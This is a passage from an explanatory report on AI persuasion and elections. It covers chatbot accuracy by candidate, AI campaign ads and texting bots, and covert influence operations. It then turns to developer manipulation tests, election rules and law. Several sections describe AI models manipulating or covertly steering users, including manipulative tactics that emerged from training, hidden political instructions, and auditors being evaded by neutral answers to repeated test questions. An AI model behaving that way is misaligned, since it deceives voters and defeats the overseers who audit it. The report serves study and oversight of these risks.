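Lin and colleagues used a model from the search company Perplexity to rate the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for the more right-wing candidate scored lower. Under the standard instructions, the difference was 22.5 points in the United States, 6.3 in Poland and about 2 in Canada. On the Massachusetts ballot measure, chatbots arguing for each side were equally accurate.

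The American gap also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write an opening reply to 400 of the American participants. The replies in favour of Trump scored 49 points lower on average. This gap is larger than the one in the experiment, partly because the experiment's chatbots made most of their errors in their first message and the pro-Trump one became more accurate as the conversation went on.

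The researchers tested in two ways whether the fact-checking model was biased. Its ratings of 207 news articles correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, who agreed with each other less closely (0.62). A group of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also agreed on average with its verdicts on all 80 chatbot statements they reviewed. The second test is less convincing because people read the model's explanation before deciding whether they agreed, and it may have persuaded them.

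The ratings also measured more than false claims. One pro-Trump message, which argued that school vouchers would improve education through competition, scored 20. The model marked it down partly for being one-sided, but any persuasive message is one-sided. A vague passage about Harris's honesty scored 0. A referee had asked whether praise for a politician's competence is a factual claim at all. Some of the 22.5 points may therefore reflect disputed opinions about Trump instead of invented facts.

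Waldron reports that Gordon Pennycook, one of the study's senior authors, relates the accuracy gap to research showing that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information than left-wing users. Models may have picked up the same inaccuracies from their training text. The pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one, and Lin and colleagues found no link between accuracy and persuasion. The harm is that some voters hear more false claims than others, even if both chatbots have instructions to be factual.

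### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI to make advertisements far more than these experiments would suggest. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) covers that year's ads up to early October. By the middle of the month, spending had reached $137 million, and Republican campaigns and their allies had produced more than 80% of the ads, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

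Campaigns spent $80 million on 170 ads, or about $470,000 per ad. Most of that probably paid for showing the ads, since generating a short video is cheap. The totals therefore show how much campaigns were willing to spend on these ads, but give little indication of what AI added to them.

Many of the ads showed opponents doing things they had never done. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes an ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, in which his opponent, James Talarico, rewrites the Book of Genesis to include six genders. Another shows an artificial version of Sherrod Brown, a Democrat from Ohio, helping himself to leftover cake at a birthday party. Few viewers would take either scene for real footage. Rahmanan suggests that such ads may be meant to be watched and shared as much as to change minds.

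A more realistic fake could deceive people about what a candidate has said. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure to warn viewers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The United States has no federal rules on AI in political ads (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) was published after the election, in which Republicans lost heavily and Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

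The result makes a large advantage from AI ads unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Talarico might have won by more without them, and a party that was already losing may have been more willing to try something new. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to randomly assign areas to receive its AI ads, conventional ads with the same message, or no ads. It would need the conventional ads to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of advertising.

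### Campaigns that text back

Chatbots that text voters for campaigns come closer to the conversations that Lin and colleagues tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used one. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" but saw it as another way to make people feel that the campaign was listening.

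Campaigns can benefit from chatbot conversations with voters even if nobody changes their mind. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026), campaigns use the chatbots to learn what each voter wants, then shape later messages around the answers. If a campaign learns that a town is worried about its hospital, it can change its leaflets there, which also reach people who never replied to a text. Some people in the texting industry expect AI to transform campaigning, while others told NPR that political texts are annoying and that AI won't fix that.

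No published experiment has shown how many votes these conversations won in the midterms. The closest thing to a measurement is one campaign's low reply rate. A campaign could learn more by texting a random half of its list and comparing turnout in the two halves, since American states record who voted. It would still need a survey to find out whether people had switched candidates, because the ballot is secret.

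### Covert operations

A foreign government or a client hiding its identity can't openly invite voters to chat with its AI, so it usually has AI write posts, comments and articles under false names. AI companies can see some of this work because it passes through their systems. Their reports give good evidence that covert operations use AI, but much less evidence that the operations influence anyone.

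OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from May 2024, covered operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The highest score any of them reached was 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. A score of 2 means that a message either appears on several platforms without catching on outside the operation's own accounts, or catches on in only one place. The top score is for a campaign that provokes a government response or violence.

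Anthropic reported a more automated case in April 2025. A commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients, both to write their comments and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral, and the people behind the real accounts may have paid no attention.

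*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring influence. The researchers studied a Russia-linked website that had started using an OpenAI model to rewrite news stories. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, apparently because of the model, and survey participants found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Because the researchers showed participants the articles, the survey could not measure how many voters came across them on their own.

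In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about swarms of AI agents, a more capable kind of operation. The agents would each keep a lasting identity and memory, join real online communities and coordinate towards a shared goal. They could test messages and spread the ones that worked, with little human supervision. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus, where people adopt a view because everyone around them seems to hold it.

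Anthropic's case had some of these features, such as many lasting identities controlled by one system. But the claim that swarms could change elections is a forecast, and no experiment has tested a full swarm on voters. The British experiments give a small reason to doubt it, because telling a model to emphasise how many people agreed made it no more persuasive than the basic instructions did. However, hearing a chatbot describe public opinion is different from seeing a hundred apparent neighbours agree.

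Low scores for spread would also be less informative about a swarm's influence. A scale based on viral posts or press coverage would miss 500 agents that each hold quiet conversations with a few people. To find out whether such an operation worked, researchers would need to know whom it had reached and compare them with similar people it had not reached.

### Voters who ask a chatbot

Chatbots can reach voters without outreach because voters come to them with questions. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). That is about a fifth of adults, but the figure includes searches on any subject, not just politics.

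*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a British survey that 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice around the 2024 general election. Only a small share of conversations are about politics. In late September 2026, for example, 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections and voting. This is compatible with the survey's estimate, because a person who has ten conversations a week and asks about an election once in two months still counts as a voter who asked.

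In experiments, Luettgau and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the web did. But McQue reported just before the midterms that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can prevent someone from voting without changing their opinions. If such errors are random, they hurt all candidates roughly equally, whereas recommendations can favour the same candidate every time.

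Before the Dutch election in October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of imaginary voters and asked which party suited them. In 56% of cases, the first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, although the country has many parties and the voters' views covered the whole range. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs.

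The Dutch result shows that advice can be skewed without favouring the left or the right. The chatbots may have picked the parties that their training text mentioned most, or treated moderate views as a weaker version of extreme ones. The test used imaginary voters, so it could not show how many real voters would follow the advice.

Campaigns and governments have a reason to influence these answers. A chatbot that searches the web relies on the pages it finds, so an influence operation can publish large numbers of articles for chatbots to read. Researchers suspect that Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, is doing this. In March 2025 the rating company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time when asked about them.

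*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that four chatbots repeated the disinformation in only 5% of their answers, much less often than NewsGuard had found, and cited the network's sites in 8%. They cited the network mostly on obscure subjects for which they could find few better sources. NewsGuard's figure was higher partly because it had asked about claims that the network was known to spread. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, a campaign would struggle to change what chatbots tell voters about a famous candidate. It might have more success in a race for a county office, where chatbots may find only a handful of pages.

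### Those who write the instructions

An AI company can change its chatbot's instructions, so it doesn't need to plant articles. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X. The term refers to the false claim that the country's white people are the victims of an organised extermination. People who had asked about unrelated subjects received paragraphs about attacks on white farmers.

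xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without permission in the early morning of 14 May, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised stricter review of such changes and began to publish Grok's system prompts. A few months earlier, another change had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for that one.

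The episode shows that one person with access can, within hours, change what a chatbot tells its users about politics, though not that anyone came to believe the claim. Users noticed at once because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen the claim, and they would have had less reason to suspect anything.

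A chatbot can also lean to one side without anyone intending it. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Democrats often agreed. When the researchers asked the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and preferred them. The study measured how slanted the answers seemed to readers, not how accurate they were, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

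*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a lean could affect votes. In it, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with one of three models, none of which had instructions to persuade. The Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This result calls for caution because the shift is larger than either of the American chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiment produced, even though those were meant to persuade. The study also compares the same people before and after the conversations, so some of the shift may come from participants who guessed what the researchers expected.

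### Votes against a margin

Whether any of this could decide an election depends on three numbers:

votes gained = voters reached × share who engage × increase in the share choosing the candidate

Suppose 2 million people vote in a state and the winner is ahead by 0.5 percentage points, or 10,000 votes. The losing side has help either from a texting campaign or from a company that instructs its chatbot to favour the candidate. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

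- **Texting:** the campaign texts 1 million voters. As in the midterm campaign that published its figures, 1.7% reply, and 15% of those have a long conversation.
- **Chatbot company:** 13% of all voters ask a chatbot about their choice, as in Britain, and half of them use this company's.
- **Effect:** each conversation works as well as those in the experiments, adding 2 percentage points (roughly the American result) or 6 (between the two Canadian ones).
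- **Timing:** nothing fades before election day, and everyone who has a conversation votes.

| Persuader | Conversations | Votes gained at 2 points | Votes gained at 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting campaign | 2,550 | 51 | 153 |
| Chatbot company | 130,000 | 2,600 | 7,800 |

A voter who switches from the winner to the loser closes the gap by two votes, so 5,000 switches would produce a tie. Even with a 6-point effect, the texting campaign would need about 33 times as many conversations to get there. The chatbot company could reverse the result with a 6-point effect but not with a 2-point one. The two persuaders' conversations are of the same quality, so the results differ only because the chatbot company talks with more voters.

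The company's figures are generous, however. They assume an eight-minute debate about the candidates, whereas a user might only ask the chatbot to explain a tax proposal. A chatbot that openly pushed one side would also soon attract attention, and in the eight-week field experiment, covert steering had less than a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. At a tenth of the effect, the company would gain 260 to 780 votes, enough to change the result only if the margin were below about 1,600 votes. A rival chatbot that favoured the other candidate could cancel out that gain.

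Elections with such a small margin are rare in any one place, but a national election includes hundreds of races. A texting campaign has to pay for messages in each race, while a single line in a chatbot's system prompt would apply to all of them.

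## What developers and laws do about persuasive models

A single line in a system prompt can affect what a chatbot tells every user, so the rules AI companies set for themselves and the laws that bind them are important. They need to address several problems. An advertiser can pay a company to make its assistant favour certain products, and a company can give its own chatbot a hidden political goal. Someone can run a persuasive open-weight model that no company monitors. A model can also learn to manipulate people during training without anyone intending it.

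### Whether persuasion counts as a severe risk

The largest developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It removed persuasion in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable.

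OpenAI did not say in that announcement which criterion persuasion failed. Measurement is an unlikely reason, since researchers had been measuring persuasion for years. The last criterion is a more likely reason, because most changes of opinion fade and people can argue against them, whereas nobody can recall a released virus. An election result is harder to reverse than a change of opinion, though.

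OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in a tracked category, and an internal safety group reviews those safeguards. No level of persuasiveness now triggers this process. OpenAI instead relies on its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that persuasion is not even among the risks OpenAI lists for further research.

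However, OpenAI released a more persuasive model while it was still tracking persuasion as a risk. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. The 2026 revision also introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, but none for manipulation. A model that slightly influenced millions of shoppers would therefore probably not reach any threshold.

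Anthropic's 2024 framework mentioned highly persuasive models as a possible risk but set no threshold, because the company thought models' ability to persuade was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic's more recent published tests in this area concern elections.

xAI does test for manipulation, but with a word game. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the new model won 8% of games against a small older model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI calls the game particularly simple and concludes that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. Yet Grok 4.20 was one of the models in the contest where AI out-persuaded elite debaters. Tricking a program into saying a word evidently has little to do with changing a person's mind about housing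 policy.

### How Google tests a model for manipulation

Google has published its materials so that others can repeat its test. The version Akbulut and colleagues used in their nine studies works as follows:

1. Participants state a starting view. They rate a public policy from 0 to 100, divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe and a risky fund, or say which of two invented food supplements they prefer.
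2. About a third of them read cards that favour one side. The others exchange at least five rounds of messages with a model that has a hidden goal, with or without instructions to use manipulative tactics.
3. Participants state their view again. The researchers count how many crossed the midpoint towards the model's side and how many who already leaned that way became surer.
4. Participants can act on their view, for instance by investing a real bonus in their chosen funds or giving up part of it for a trial of the supplement.
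5. The researchers compare the odds of each outcome with the odds among people who read the cards.

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views. The cards may have been unusually convincing there because they were made to look like reviews from a focus group. Results also varied by country, with clear differences between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tests on one subject in one country could easily misjudge its model.

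Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a release test with 610 people in Britain, 421 of whom talked with a model. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed more minds than the cards used for comparison, but not clearly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model was not close to the alert threshold, a warning level below the main threshold. Google gave no figure for the alert threshold alongside the results, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came.

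The study was also small, with 421 people across the two models. If each model was assigned half of them and about half of all participants changed sides, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points between the models in how many people changed sides. It could easily have missed a smaller difference.

Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user decide. This looks like the kind that can emerge from training. But Google judges the threshold mainly by how many people change their minds, so more frequent manipulation does not by itself bring a model closer to it.

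### What the threshold would trigger

If a model reached the alert threshold, Google would assess how close it was to the main threshold and plan a response. A model that reached the main threshold would need safeguards, such as more safety training, monitoring or identity checks on users. Google would also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body would have to approve the safety case before the model's release. Google recommends protecting the model's parameters well enough to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals from stealing them. It advises against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself.

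Google allows exceptions. It can count a release as adding little risk if a rival's equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, and it can publish a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement and for offering limited accountability to outsiders.

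The manipulation threshold concerns misuse, mainly by people outside the company. Google considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient for insiders. Those controls could stop one employee from secretly changing a system prompt, as xAI said had happened with Grok, but not a change that management had approved.

### Rules for campaigns and instructions to models

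Developers' usage rules differ most on campaign messages. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, bans political ads in ChatGPT and the use of its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use the products for planning, translation, internal briefings and everyday writing. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) bans deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and misleading information about voting, but treats requests to create campaign content as legitimate. Using a model to write mass texts that argue honestly for a candidate would therefore break OpenAI's rules but not necessarily Anthropic's.

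Anthropic tested whether its models followed its rules on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations, in which someone tried to build an influence operation step by step, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. A determined operator can try again and so still has a fair chance of success, although Anthropic also monitors use of its models after release.

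Anthropic also tested whether models could run an influence campaign without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards, though Anthropic says the models would still need substantial human direction. The difference matters for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

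Companies also give their models rules about steering users. OpenAI says its Model Spec tells models not to manipulate people or hide relevant facts and viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction, but the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the models people use do not yet fully follow it. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for treating political viewpoints with equal depth, and the system prompt on Claude.ai tells it to do the same. Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness.

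These defaults protect users of the developer's own app more than customers of other businesses that build on the model, because those businesses write their own system prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the models that argued covertly about basic income in the eight-week field experiment, and OpenAI models promoted sponsored flights when a travel agent's instructions favoured those flights. The problem can get worse as models become better at following system prompts. When system prompts encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of xAI's test scenarios, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to Grok 4.20's improved ability to follow such prompts.

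### European law

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The main ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. They are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
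4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition excludes most of the persuasion in the experiments. The hidden sales assistant changed which e-book people chose, but ending up with a second-choice novel is not a significant harm. A chatbot that tricked someone in debt into taking a payday loan would come much closer to meeting the condition. A separate ban also covers AI that exploits people's economic hardship. Political steering is harder to count as significant harm because each voter moves only a little. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

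Developers also cannot directly test for the harm the Act requires. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically inflict significant harm on their participants, so they measured small stakes such as part of a bonus. They argue for counting manipulative tactics as well.

Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, it might apply to manipulation that a model learned in training, though a developer could argue that the manipulation was not purposeful. The ban also covers people who use open-weight models, but the authorities have to find those people to enforce it.

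A voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of four large-scale risks that developers should assess. By signing the code, OpenAI has committed to assessing this risk in Europe, though its own framework no longer tracks it. The code's safety rules are aimed at models trained with enormous computing power, so they would probably not cover the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that became about as persuasive as an early GPT-4o once a reward model selected its replies.

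Separate EU rules, which took full effect in October 2025, require political ads to carry a label and disclose who paid, how much, and how the ad was targeted. A political party that paid for a chatbot to promote it would probably have to comply. It is much less clear whether a slant that an AI company adds for its own reasons counts as an advertisement.

### American law

The main federal protection is an old law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. An assistant that claimed to be impartial while taking money to recommend a laptop would probably break it, whether that assistant was a person or a model. But the law concerns commerce, so it generally does not apply to a company that steers its users' politics.

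Congress has not passed a general law on AI in election messages. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a Senate bill that would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. More than two dozen states have their own laws on election deepfakes. Such laws mostly cover fake images, audio and video, and would not apply to a chatbot that argues in text under its own name. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices, so a campaign generally needs a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an AI voice.

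Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots if they deceive people to sell something or influence a vote. The law would cover fake human accounts like those on the Reddit forum if they were promoting a candidate. It doesn't affect ChatGPT or Claude, whose users already know they are talking to AI, and in experiments an AI label hardly reduced persuasion. California and New York have since required companion apps to remind certain users that they are not talking to a person.

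### Checking a chatbot from outside

A law against hidden steering is of little use if nobody can detect the steering. An outside auditor can detect it by sending a chatbot the same questions every month and comparing the answers, without the company's cooperation or a survey of its users.

Suppose an auditor asks a model the same 400 ordinary questions about jobs, taxes and money in March and again in April. The number of answers that favour a basic income rises from 8 (2%) to 40 (10%). An increase that large would almost never happen by chance. An auditor who asks only about relevant subjects can find a hidden instruction long before it measurably affects public opinion.

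The auditor would then have to find the cause, since a new version of the model or a week of news about basic income could also change the answers. Asking other companies' chatbots the same questions would help rule out the news. If the developer also sells access to the model without the app's system prompt, the auditor can check whether the slant appears there too. That would suggest it came from training, and its absence would suggest an instruction in the system prompt.

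Mirrored questions can reveal bias even in the first month. xAI measures sycophancy by writing versions of a real question, such as one about UFO sightings, that express opposite beliefs, then checking whether the answers differ. An auditor could similarly ask for the case for and against each party's tax plan and compare the detail and caveats in the answers. Anthropic has published its questions and method for testing political balance, so others can run that test.

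A company that wanted to hide its steering could recognise the repeated questions and answer them neutrally. Auditors can make this harder by rewording the questions and using ordinary accounts. Personalisation is harder to deal with. Williams and colleagues' model gave harmful encouragement to only 2% of its simulated users, and an auditor with a blank account would have missed it. To find such behaviour, auditors need accounts with different histories, or conversations that real users have agreed to share.

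The table shows which of the four problems each measure would catch.

| Measure | Advertiser's instruction | Company's hidden political goal | Open-weight model run by a stranger | Manipulation learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's threshold | No | No | Only for Google's models, before release | Only if it changes far more minds |
| Developers' usage rules | If deceptive | Only for business customers | No | No |
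| EU ban on manipulation | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely | Yes, if harmful and traceable | Possibly |
| EU political advertising rules | No | If a political sponsor pays | If used in a campaign and traceable | No |
| US law on deceptive business | Yes, if misleading | Generally not | If used to sell and traceable | If it misleads customers |
| California's bot law | No | No | If it poses as a person to sell or win votes | No |
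| Outside audits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, though the cause may be unclear |

Open-weight models are the hardest to control this way, because most of the measures depend on finding whoever is running the model.

### The case against regulation

People often want an AI to persuade them, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite demand for this in tutoring, weight management and learning new skills. A legal limit on how much a model may change people's opinions would treat good advice and manipulation alike, and might forbid a chatbot that is unusually good at getting people to stop smoking. The AI Act avoids part of this problem because its ban on manipulative AI is not meant to affect lawful medical treatment or ordinary, legal advertising.

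Free speech is a stronger objection in the United States, where the Constitution protects most political speech, including much that is false. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as anyone's speech. Even if it does not, banning its arguments would limit what users can read and ask about.

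Officials who decide what counts as manipulation could use that power against opinions they dislike. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes that AI companies already face accusations from the right that their models are biased against conservatives. A company could also make accurate answers vaguer for fear of a fine.

Restrictions may also favour campaigns that already have money, because they can hire canvassers if they lose access to chatbots and poorer campaigns can't afford to. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, put spending on online political advertising in the 2024 American elections at $1.9 billion, and argue that cheap chatbots could let smaller campaigns hold conversations that once required a large staff.

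These objections are strongest against limits on how persuasive a model may be or which side it may argue for. They are weaker against rules on hidden sponsors and invented evidence, since a chatbot that helps people stop smoking needs neither. Even disclosure rules can reduce legitimate speech. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU because of the advertising rules. Their withdrawal also shut out campaigns that would have willingly named their sponsors.
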